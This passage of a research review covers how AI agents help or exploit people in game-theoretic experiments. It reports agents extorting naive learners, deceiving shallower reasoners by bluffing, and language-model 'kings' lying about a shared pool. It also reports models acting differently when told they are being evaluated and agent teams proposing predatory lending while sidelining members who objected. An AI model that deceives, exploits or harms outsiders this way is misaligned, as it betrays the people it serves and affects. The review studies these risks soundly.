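Meulemans and colleagues also tested a two-player version of the Cleanup game, in which either agent can briefly freeze the other. The stronger, learning-aware agents took advantage of naive partners by getting them to do more of the cleaning and to freeze the learning-aware agents less often. The naive agents still earned more than they did with partners trained by other methods, because less freezing and pollution left more apples for both agents.

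In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that quick adaptation can be a weakness. They trained an agent to recognise an unfamiliar opponent and adjust to it within a single game of 100 rounds. They then froze its underlying network and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned only between games, so it adapted more slowly, but it learned to extort the first. An AI that adjusts quickly to each user might likewise do badly against a person who holds firm and knows how the AI will respond.

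When Weis and colleagues trained two of the extorting agents against each other, both became more cooperative. Agents also learned to cooperate when they played half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of opponent they faced. They ended up defecting if they knew their opponent's identity or played only against other learners. All these agents had the same actions and rewards, so the experiments separate learning speed from other advantages a real AI might have over a person.

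### Reasoning more deeply about the other agent

An AI may also understand the human better than the human understands it. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) study agents that differ in their theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. An agent in their model can represent only agents that reason less deeply than it does, so it mistakes a deeper reasoner for some simpler type.

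The main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of 10%. If the receiver accepts, both keep their shares, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver expects one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two are selfish and start with low offers, but they offer more after a refusal, one as long as it can keep at least 10% for itself and the other at least 50%. Against a selfish sender, the receiver does best by refusing low offers until they improve. Refusing a random sender's offer doesn't affect the next one, so the receiver accepts whatever it gets.

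A deeper sender exploits this by posing as a random one. It opens with a generous offer that a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other sequence, so the receiver never has to give up its mistaken belief. The deeper sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's own minimum share.

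Alon and colleagues found the same pattern in a zero-sum game with two possible sets of payoffs. One player chooses a row and knows which set applies, while the other chooses a column without knowing the set. Neither sees the payoffs until the end of 12 rounds. The table shows the row player's winnings.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
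| **Game 2, Top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Game 2, Bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In game 1, a row player who ignores the column player's reasoning chooses Top, because its payoff averages 2 across the columns, compared with 2/3 for Bottom. The column player infers that they are in game 1 and safely chooses Middle. A row player who reasons more deeply starts with Bottom instead. The column player then wrongly concludes that they are in game 2, chooses Left and loses 4. (The paper's text swaps Left and Middle, but its payoffs give this result.) The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points.

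If the column player reasons one step deeper than the row player, it recognizes the bluff. When the row player goes Bottom in game 1, this column player chooses Right and wins 2. The row player cannot model an opponent that expects the bluff, so it attributes its losses to random choices and keeps bluffing. Deep reasoning therefore does not protect an agent from an opponent that reasons more deeply.

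### How the shallower agent can defend itself

A person can notice that something is wrong without understanding the trick. Alon and colleagues give the weaker agent a similar ability with the ℵ-mechanism (aleph-mechanism), which detects behaviour that none of the agent's models predicts. It makes two checks for each type of opponent the agent knows about.

The first check compares the opponent's actions with simulated actions of that type. In the ultimatum game, it compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program. A long run of identical offers compresses far better than random offers usually do. The second check compares the agent's total reward with what it should have earned. Offers from a random sender average 50%, so a receiver that accepts them all should collect about 6 units in 12 rounds. A receiver that has collected much less has reason to suspect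 that the sender isn't random.

If the opponent fails these checks for every known type, the agent stops relying on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers. In the zero-sum game, it switches to the action with the best worst-case reward.

Refusing every offer hurts the receiver as well as the sender, but it works as a threat because the deeper sender can predict it. To avoid triggering the refusal, the sender has to vary its offers and give more away. This defence reduced the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's by more than 40%. In the zero-sum game, where the row player used it against the deeper column player, both ended up with 0. In this respect, the AI's skill at predicting the human helps the human, since an AI that couldn't foresee the refusal would have no reason to change its behaviour.

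The defence can also hurt the receiver, because a sensitive alarm goes off even when the sender really is random, and the receiver then turns down money for no reason. Some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half against one of the deceptive senders, and no setting was best against every sender. The sender can also simulate the alarm and exploit the receiver as much as possible without triggering it. Narrowing the gap between the two agents therefore does not always help the weaker one.

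*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, again reports fairer outcomes and less exploitation in both games. Some of the same researchers had already studied the danger of too much suspicion. *Between prudence and paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that deep reasoning supports both successful deception and sensible scepticism when it suits the opponent, but that agents that reason too deeply for the situation become paranoid and lose both trust and reward. *Theory-of-Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* (Alon, 2026) treats both this overthinking and manipulation as risks.

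The same ability seems to extend beyond these small games. In *Readable Minds* (2026), language-model poker agents with a memory of past hands built models of their opponents. They departed from standard play to exploit the weaknesses they found, and sometimes bluffed because they predicted that a particular opponent would fold.

### How the rewards change the answer

The same capability can help or harm the human, depending on the AI's rewards. For example, the AI's ability to commit can do either in the Up-Down game if we change only the AI's rewards. The human still gets 1 for Up-Left and Down-Right and 0 otherwise.

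| AI's rewards | Human's reward in equilibrium | Human's reward when the AI commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Same as the human's** | 1 or 0.5 | 1 |
| **As in the original game** | 1 | About 0.5 |
| **Opposite to the human's** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the human and the AI share rewards, there are two good outcomes, and they may fail to coordinate on one of them. By committing to Up or Down, the AI settles which outcome they aim for, so its commitment can only help. When their rewards are opposite, commitment makes no difference, because the human can already guarantee an average of 0.5 by choosing at random, and the AI can prevent the human from averaging more.

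Commitment harms the human only in the original game, where the agents' interests partly agree. The AI gains when the human goes Right, so it commits to going Down half the time to induce that choice. The combined reward rises from 2 to 3, but the human's share falls to the level that a fully adversarial AI could impose. The AI could have committed to always going Down, which would have left the human with 1, so the human's loss comes from the AI maximizing its own reward.

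Deeper reasoning about the other agent also helps when goals are shared. Alon and colleagues note that influencing someone's beliefs in a cooperative game usually means giving them information they lack. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's pragmatic robot benefits the human by working out what the human is trying to tell it. But in both of Alon and colleagues' games, where rewards were mixed or opposed, deeper reasoning allowed the stronger agent to deceive the weaker one.

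The evidence on planning horizon covers a narrower range of rewards, since Harris and Suo's maze had only independent ones. In that maze, planning further ahead worsened the conflict only by making it worthwhile for the AI to trap the human. Other forms of capability don't consistently increase or reduce competition either. Larger networks made Leibo and colleagues' agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. In Disempower-Grid, an assistant that could move boxes from anywhere harmed the bystander less often than one that had to push or pull them.

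Greater capability does not always make an AI more competitive. It is most dangerous to the human when the AI's goals differ from the human's and the AI can predict how the human will adapt. Such an AI can do harm even if it is not hostile and learns no faster than the human.

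## Whether the human is modelled realistically

An AI agent that can predict a person's behaviour can use the prediction to help or exploit them. But during training the agent usually interacts with a human model, a program that stands in for the person, so it learns to predict that program. A result about people and AI is only as good as the human model behind it, and researchers use very different ones.

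| Human model | How it chooses actions | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen optimal policy** | Does what worked best before the AI started learning | Mistakes, and any response to the trained AI |
| **Path planner** | Follows a planned route to a fixed goal | Mistakes, changes of mind and learning |
| **Imitation** | Copies what people did in recorded games | Sensible behaviour in situations the recordings don't cover |
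| **Imitation plus search** | Plans ahead while staying close to the recorded behaviour | Learning from one game to the next |
| **Varied group of programs** | Each program follows habits it developed in training | Habits and tastes that only people have |
| **Simulated learner** | Improves with practice according to assumed rules | Ways of learning that don't fit the rules |

Harris and Suo modelled the human as a frozen optimal policy, and Yang and colleagues used a path planner. Neither group tested its AI agents with people, but researchers have done so for the other four kinds of human model. In most of those tests, the person and the AI shared a score, so the results show how well an AI can help a person but little about how the two would compete.

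### A human who never adapts

Harris and Suo's human agent never reacts to the trained AI. A real person who kept losing out would try something else, so the model probably exaggerates how badly people would do beside an AI that was only somewhat more capable.

Harris accepts that the model does not suit this transitional period. A reader asked about chess, where a player in a strong position can answer whatever the opponent does. Harris replied that the model is of little use there too, because it could only represent a person playing a superintelligent AI, not two players of similar strength.

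As Harris and Suo warn, the result also depends on the seed policy that the human agent learns alongside. For example, in the one-step game from the first section, going Left earns the human 4 if the AI also goes Left and 1 otherwise, while going Right always earns 2. If the seed policy goes Left with probability *p*, going Left earns the human 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, so the human learns to go Left only if *p* is above 1/3.

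With the usual seed policy, *p* is 1/2, so the human goes Left and gets either 4 or 1, depending on the trained AI's goals. Changing only the seed policy, so that *p* is 1/4, removes this effect, because the human then goes Right and gets 2 whether the trained AI shares its goals or opposes them.

A human who adapts could do better by abandoning a policy that the AI was exploiting, but a patient AI can also steer a human who learns. Harris and Suo report no experiment with an adaptive human, so the size and even the direction of the error from leaving out adaptation are unknown.

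### Why a shared goal was not enough in Overcooked

Two agents with the same goal can still work badly together if one has the wrong idea of how the other behaves. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in agents that had trained only with other programs. Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, or playing with copies of themselves. This works well in competitive games such as Go, partly because an opponent's mistakes help the program. In one competitive example from the paper, an AI chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative example, the AI chooses a move that should earn both players 8, but they get only 1 when the person doesn't respond as expected.

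Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained two imitators on separate halves of these recordings to predict what a person would do in each situation. One imitator was the AI's training partner, and the other stood in for a new human partner in the tests.

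Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but badly with the test partner. The agent trained with an imitator did much better. Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play in all five kitchens, with each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with an imitator scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the other agents in the remaining two.

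This advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In one kitchen with two pots, for example, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and would wait there for a soup while the person was filling the bottom one. The agent and the person had the same reward, so conflicting goals cannot explain the failure.

An inaccurate human model can also hurt an agent's performance. Carroll and colleagues wrote a planning program that did well when it had an exact model of its test partner, a program that imitated human players. When it used a different imitator as its model, it got stuck in loops. Learning agents had similar trouble with unfamiliar behaviour. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that even in the simplest kitchen, a person could confuse them by leaving plates on several counters. The agents, including the one that had trained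 with an imitator, stood in corners or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again.

### Variety instead of realism

Later researchers often replaced the single imitator with a varied group of programs. They reasoned that if an AI had trained with enough kinds of partner, it would find little unfamiliar in how a real person played. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in a kitchen where the cooks have to walk around a central counter. Only the agent trained with partners that followed different conventions, such as which way to walk, beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner.

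Partners can follow different conventions and still all want the same thing. A person who shares the game's score with an AI may also care about something the score leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though it takes more moves. An AI that has trained only with efficient cooks has never seen anyone make tomato soup, and it spoils the person's plan.

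In *Assistax*, Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in simulated care tasks such as feeding and bathing. For each task, they trained 630 simulated people who differed in their disabilities and in how hard, how fast and how often they preferred the robot to touch them. Robots did worse with new simulated people who had unfamiliar combinations of preferences. The gap was much smaller when the new people resembled those in training.

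The strongest results in Overcooked come from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which varied the kitchens as well as the partners. The researchers first trained several agents by self-play across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens, and kept copies from early, middle and late in training to represent different skill levels. They then trained the final agent with these copies as partners, again in many kitchens. This agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do.

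Seventy-three people played short games with this agent and five older ones in two kitchens that the new agent had never seen. It scored significantly higher than each of the others, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. In one situation, its behaviour depended on its partner's skill. It put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was skilled, relying on them to add another. If the partner was unskilled, it chose a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

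None of this required human data in training, which counts against the idea that an AI needs a realistic human model to work well with people. Variety among the partners cannot fully explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues measured how much partners' choices differed in the same state, their own partners scored 0.30, while those of three older methods scored between 0.31 and 0.43. Training in many kitchens probably explains part of it, and removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agent's performance. But everyone in Overcooked knows the recipe, so the AI has to work out how its partner will cook but not what they want.

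### Building a house from an unseen plan

In an assistance game, only the human knows the goal. Most earlier experiments with these games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game based on Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person has the plan of a house, and an AI assistant helps build the house without seeing the plan.

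The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell contains air or one of nine types of block. The two players share a reward, which rises by 1 when either places a correct block or removes a wrong one, and falls by 1 for each mistake. An assistant can dig out a foundation while knowing very little about the plan, but needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to high reward. It failed because the assistant had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from a very noisy reward. The reward was noisy because it was shared, so it depended partly on the person's actions, and because even a sensible guess about the plan would sometimes lose a point. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost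 nothing.

Some adjustments helped a little, including one that rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant would have a reason to stop the person from building and do the work itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from deciding how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules, so it can calculate what each move leads to. An assistant cannot do this, because the reward depends on the hidden plan and the next state depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to predict both. Each simulated step of the search works as follows:

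1. The program picks a promising action for the assistant.
2. It draws a likely human action from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the plans that the network considers possible.
4. It moves to the resulting state and repeats the process until it reaches a state it has not yet examined, whose value the network estimates.

If the network assigns a 70% probability that an empty cell should contain stone, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the assistant should place it. At a probability of 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant should work elsewhere until the person reveals more of the plan.

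The table shows the results for a simulated person that imitates human players, on 1,000 houses that the assistants had not trained on.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| **Standard algorithm** | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| **Standard algorithm with adjustments** | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| **AssistanceZero** | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

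With AssistanceZero, the simulated person finished more of the house with 21% fewer actions. The trained network did just as well without search during the game, so the improvement comes from better training.

### Which human model trains the best assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight human models. They had recorded 18 games by five people, with an experienced player as the assistant in half of the games. Two of the models were trained only to maximise reward, without the recordings. Three were trained to imitate the recorded play, and three combined imitation with piKL, a search method that looks for rewarding actions while staying close to what a person would do. The table compares the two reward-maximising models with the best model of each other type. Prediction error measures how poorly a model predicted the actions of people building alone.

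| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward only, standard algorithm** | 12.23 | 99% |
| **Reward only, AlphaZero** | 6.85 | 100% |
| **Imitation** | 1.89 | 41% |
| **Imitation plus search** | 1.98 | 75% |
| **Real people** | – | 80% |

Imitation plus search gave people's actual actions a typical probability of about 14%, compared with about one in 200,000 for the worst model, assuming the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual. The models that only maximised reward built much faster than people do, and very differently. Imitation alone predicted single actions best, but its small errors built up until it fell far behind people. Adding search made the predictions slightly worse but brought building speed close to people's.

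Assistants trained with a human model that combined imitation and search generally did best when paired with the other human models. Those trained with reward-maximising human models did worst. This is a reason for caution about Harris and Suo's results, because their human agent also maximises reward and learns nothing from human data.

For the test with real players, Laidlaw and colleagues chose an assistant that had trained with imitation plus search. Sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human, and with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They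 were impressed that it learned from corrections, as it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they removed one or two.

This is good evidence that an AI can help people while uncertain about their goal, even in a game far too large to solve exactly. But the sample was small, and participants could see the plan as a transparent outline, so they always knew exactly what they wanted. The study did not test people with vague or changing goals.

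The AI trained against a fixed human policy, as in Harris and Suo's experiments, but here it became a useful assistant because it shared the human's reward and the human policy came from people, some of whom had worked with a helper. A fixed human policy therefore does not by itself make the AI harmful.

Developers of chatbots face the same choice of human model when they train with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares an assistant trained with a role-playing language model to one trained with a user model based on real people's behaviour. When people tried both, the second assistant won 57.3% of the comparisons. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant learned useful ways of asking questions from simulated users, but real people answered fewer questions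 than the simulation had prepared it for. They may have stopped once they felt they had said enough, whereas the simulation modelled impatience with only a simple rule.

### Strong partners for weaker players

A very strong AI may be a poor partner because it leaves a weaker player in situations they cannot handle. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem in chess. The strong player was Leela, a program that plays far better than any human, and the weak player was Maia, which imitates people rated about 1100, around the 20th percentile on a popular chess website.

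In their tag-team game, each side has one strong and one weak player, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them will make it. A brilliant move is useless if it works only when followed by another brilliant move, since the weak partner may have to find it. Hamade and colleagues built three engines that take this into account:

- The tree engine searches ahead using only Maia's judgement of moves and positions.
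- The expector considers the next two moves and averages over the four combinations of strong and weak players who might make them.
- The attuned engine is a copy of Leela with extra training on games between mixed teams.

Each engine teamed up with Maia against a team of Leela and another Maia. In the table, draws count as half a win.

| Maia's partner | Tag-team score against Leela's team | Score against Leela in ordinary chess |
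|---|---|---|
| **Expector** | 66.5% | 14% |
| **Tree engine** | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| **Attuned engine** | 55% | 12.5% |
| **Another Maia** | 7.5% | 0% |

All three engines beat Leela as partners, although they lose to it badly in ordinary chess. A second Maia did terribly, so weakness alone is not an advantage. The engines also won, with scores between 55% and 60%, in a game called hand and brain, where the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player decides how to move it.

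The engines gained partly by exploiting the weak player on the other team. A version of the expector that only set traps for that player scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57%. Both versions used the same model of a weak player.

The advantage shrank or disappeared when the model did not fit the partner. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with imitations of 23 individual players, while it relied on a general model of players with similar ratings. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it won significantly more than half the points with 18 of the 23. They also tried a weakened version of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, as a junior player about as strong as Maia but with a different style. The expector built for Maia scored only 44% with it, so matching the partner's skill is not enough if the AI misjudges their style. All of these partners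 were programs, so the engines' value to human players remains untested.

### A person who gets better with practice

A chess engine can adapt to a player's weakness, but a teacher tries to remove it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI coach for people learning to race drones in a simulator. The coach combines the learner's command with that of an expert program:

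command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

The coach chooses λ from moment to moment. If the expert would turn at 10 degrees per second and the learner at 2, the drone turns at 8 when λ is 0.75 and at 4 when λ is 0.25.

The learner is rewarded for flying well now, with whatever help is available. The coach's reward is the value of independence, which is how well the learner would do from this point on if the coach stopped helping. Suppose constant help lets a learner score 10 per lap but only 4 alone, while lighter help gives them 7 now and 8 alone. The learner would then get more reward from constant help, although lighter help would earn the coach more.

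Wang and colleagues describe coaching as a non-cooperative game, even though the coach is trying to benefit the learner. This complicates the case for giving an AI the human's own reward. An assistant that shared a learner's wish for fast drone laps would fly the drone itself. A defender of assistance games could reply that many learners also want to improve and that the shared reward should include this, but the AI would then need a model of how its help changes the learner.

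The simulated learner in Wang and colleagues' experiment has a skill level θ between 0 and 1. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β(θ) × Q), where Q is the action's value according to an expert and β rises with skill. As its skill increases, the learner goes from acting almost at random to nearly always picking good actions. A success can raise or lower θ, and a failure can raise it. Beginners gain most from success and skilled learners from failure. Calculating the value of independence at every step would take too long, so the coach trained on increases in skill instead.

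Thirty-three people then trained for up to 15 laps, or about 40 minutes, with one of three coaches. They operated only two of the drone's four controls, and flew two test laps before training and two after. The table gives the average improvement.

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained to build skill** | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| **Reduces help on a fixed schedule** | 11.3% | 2.00 |
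| **Intervenes as little as possible** | 6.2% | 1.11 |

Only the group with the skill-building coach improved significantly on both measures. But with 11 people in each group, the differences between that coach and the other two could be due to chance (p-values between 0.09 and 0.16). The study did not test how long the improvement lasted.

Wang and colleagues based the rules for how the simulated learner improves on general ideas about teaching, not on records of people learning to fly. They varied the rates of improvement during training so that the coach would not depend on one kind of learner. They consider the rules good enough for drone racing but think the rules may miss much of how people learn more complex skills.

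## Whether language-model agents behave as the small models predict

In most of the experiments so far, the AI agent pursues whatever reward the researcher writes into the game. Language models such as GPT and Claude instead get their goals from training, first to predict huge amounts of text and then to follow instructions and rules of conduct. When such a model plays a game, the payoffs are in its prompt, but nothing forces it to maximise them. It may try to win, try to be fair, or act out the role that the prompt seems to suggest. Several experiments from 2026 show how these agents behave when interests conflict.

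### A king among peasants

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had language models share a renewable resource, following an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker had run with people. Four agents play up to 12 rounds with a pool that starts at 120 dollars. An agent can normally take up to 30 per round, in multiples of 3. Whatever is left doubles before the next round, up to a cap of 120, so the group can take 60 from a full pool every round without shrinking it. If less than 12 is left, the pool collapses and the game ends. In each round, an agent earns

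payoff = (amount it takes)/3 + (amount left at the end)/4

An agent that takes 3 dollars from the pool earns 1 dollar, but every agent's share of the pool falls by 75 cents. The agent gains 25 cents overall and the group loses 2 dollars, which makes the game a social dilemma.

Borah compared four conditions. In the first, all four agents have equal powers and choose simultaneously. In the second, three workers choose first, then a boss with the same limit of 30 sees what they took and chooses. In the third, a king also chooses last but has no limit, so it can take everything the three peasants leave. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and it can lie. Eleven models played each condition five times.

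| Condition | Runs that lasted all 12 rounds | Average fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal agents** | 52 of 55 | – |
| **Boss** | 36 of 55 | 34.5% |
| **King** | 15 of 55 | 72.7% |
| **King who can lie** | 7 of 55 | 87.3% |

The pool collapsed sooner with models whose boss or king took a larger share of what the others had left in the pool. Across the eleven models, the correlation between that share and survival time was −0.86. This follows partly from the rules, since a king that takes everything ends the game at once.

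The limit on the boss mattered a great deal for some models. With GPT-5, the pool survived every run under a boss but no run under a king, where it lasted 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-5's boss took more than an equal share in every round, so the limit protected the pool. When Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models, the results barely changed.

Across the six models that Borah checked for lying, kings lied about the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating its size. Lying shifted payoffs towards the king but had no statistically clear effect on how long the pool lasted.

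These results fit the prediction that an agent with more power will do more harm, but most of the kings also reduced their own earnings. Suppose each peasant takes 12, which leaves 84. A king that takes 24 leaves 60, which doubles to 120. The king earns 8 + 15 = 23 and can do the same in the next round. A king that takes all 84 earns 28 once and nothing afterwards. Taking everything is better only for a king that values the next round at less than 5/28, or about 18%, of the current one. A selfish AI with a long planning horizon, like those in the small simulated worlds, would therefore avoid emptying the pool before the last round.

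When Borah asked six of the models to choose between an immediate grab and a sustainable strategy with a higher total payoff, they chose the sustainable strategy at least 92% of the time, so a failure to recognize the better strategy does not explain the collapses. The prompt may partly explain them. The king's instructions give a formula for the current month's payoff but set no goal for the whole game, which leaves the model to determine how much weight to give future payoffs. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor would specify that weight.

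GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash were exceptions. With an unlimited king, each kept the pool from collapsing in all five runs. GPT-4o's king took about 30% of what the peasants left, and Gemini's took only 15%. But when the king could lie, the pool collapsed in two of GPT-4o's five runs and in all of Gemini's.

The experiment is a limited test of what a more capable AI would do to people. The same model plays all four roles in a run, so the king has more authority than the peasants but no more skill. No people take part, and the models are older than today's best. Five runs per condition is also few, especially since Borah turned off random variation in the models' answers. Gemini's five runs with an unlimited king had nearly identical results, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

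Borah compares the kings' first moves with those of 19 people in the original experiment. The people took 18.16 on average, GPT-4o took 17.40 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini took 72.60. The people played only one round, so they had no future income to protect. The language models had eleven more rounds to play, yet most of the six in this comparison took more than the people did.

### Why an agent cooperates

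GPT-4o's king may have held back because it cared about the peasants or because it wanted to preserve its own income. The last round helps separate these explanations because the king has no future income left to protect. In the runs that Borah describes, the king took about 15 in round 11 and about 75 in round 12. Taking 75 raises the king's payoff by 6.25 and lowers each peasant's by 18.75, so a king that gave the peasants' payoffs more than a ninth of the weight of its own would have taken nothing.

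Human readers, however, classed nine out of ten sampled explanations by GPT-4o's unlimited king as prosocial, meaning concerned with the group's welfare.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue that researchers need to identify why agents cooperate, because different causes lead to different behaviour in other situations. For example, an agent that helps a copy of itself out of concern for the copy should keep helping when their interests conflict, whereas one that helps because the copy shares its goals should stop.

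To tell such causes apart, Perrault and Wilder built a simulated economy in which models earn credits by completing tasks. Each model pays 10 credits per round to keep running and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. The model under test chooses between packages that assign tasks and wages to both itself and another model. Perrault and Wilder changed one feature at a time, such as how they described the other model or whether future partners would see the choice. If a model is more generous when future partners will see its choice, reputation explains at least some of its generosity.

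GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own if the other model was a copy or had similar goals, and less otherwise. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every other model's credits as highly as its own. Both would share credits with a copy in private. Sol became more generous when its choices were public, mainly toward less similar models, while publicity made little difference to Fable.

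Self-interest could not explain everything Sol did. It often accepted its own shutdown if this gave 10,000 extra credits to a model described as its "continuation". It almost never did so for a "fork", although the two descriptions differed only in that word. Perrault and Wilder read this as a sign that Sol cares about the other model's welfare when that model seems close enough to itself.

Fable was also less generous in some conditions. It was more likely to let another model shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games. When Perrault and Wilder told the models that the game was an evaluation, repeated many times and scored by a model's average credits, Fable began to favour its own copies, while Sol mostly kept more for itself.

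Perrault and Wilder present these results mainly as a demonstration of method, because changes in framing can greatly alter how current models behave. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. GLM 5.3, the third model, mentioned that the situation might be artificial in 19% of its ordinary responses. It did so in only 46% of responses even when told that it was in an evaluation, so the lack of such a mention is weak evidence that a model believes the situation is real.

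### Groups of agents serving a client

Several copies of a model can also behave differently from one copy working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents with different roles. In ten tasks, the agents worked as consultants for a business client. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In every task, the client's goal conflicted with other people's interests.

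With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the client better on average but scored lower on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, the ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic, Claude's developer, has published for the model. In one task, which Shen and colleagues describe in a blog post on the study, a bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers because this would be predatory lending, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

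The agents in a team shared a goal, so the harm from their cooperation fell on outsiders, much as Yang and colleagues' assistant harmed a bystander while serving its user. Dividing the work contributed to this harm, since an agent responsible only for financial projections seldom considered how the whole plan would affect borrowers. When some agents raised concerns by email, the others ignored the emails and left those agents out of later messages.

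Single agents refused tasks more often than teams did, but this accounted for only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores on the consultancy tasks. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals.

The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task it stayed at 0.14 because both improved equally. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models. Good behaviour by a single agent therefore does not guarantee good behaviour by a team, though teams do not always behave worse than single agents.

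### People playing with language models

In experiments that pair language models with people, the models have often cooperated more. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* paid each player 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated in the first round, and its play was closest to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

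Without chat, the strategy that best fit about 40% of people was to defect every time. Against tit-for-tat, this earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each later one. Games were expected to last five rounds, so it earns a total of 105 on average, compared with 150 for cooperating throughout. Many people therefore earned less by trying to exploit the AI than they would have by cooperating. Chatting with the AI almost eliminated constant defection. The AI was willing to cooperate but not easy to exploit, because it kept punishing defection for longer than people did.

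People had more success against language models in a traffic game. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 20 players chose between two roads for 40 rounds. Each trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of players on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each round, all players saw a message naming the road that had less traffic in the previous round and warning that many others might switch to it.

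All-human groups stayed close to an even split and averaged about 62 minutes. In mixed groups, copies of GPT-5.4 mini mostly avoided the recommended road because of the warning, so it had little traffic. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take that road, and the share choosing it rose from 62% in the early rounds to 95% in the last ten. The people averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

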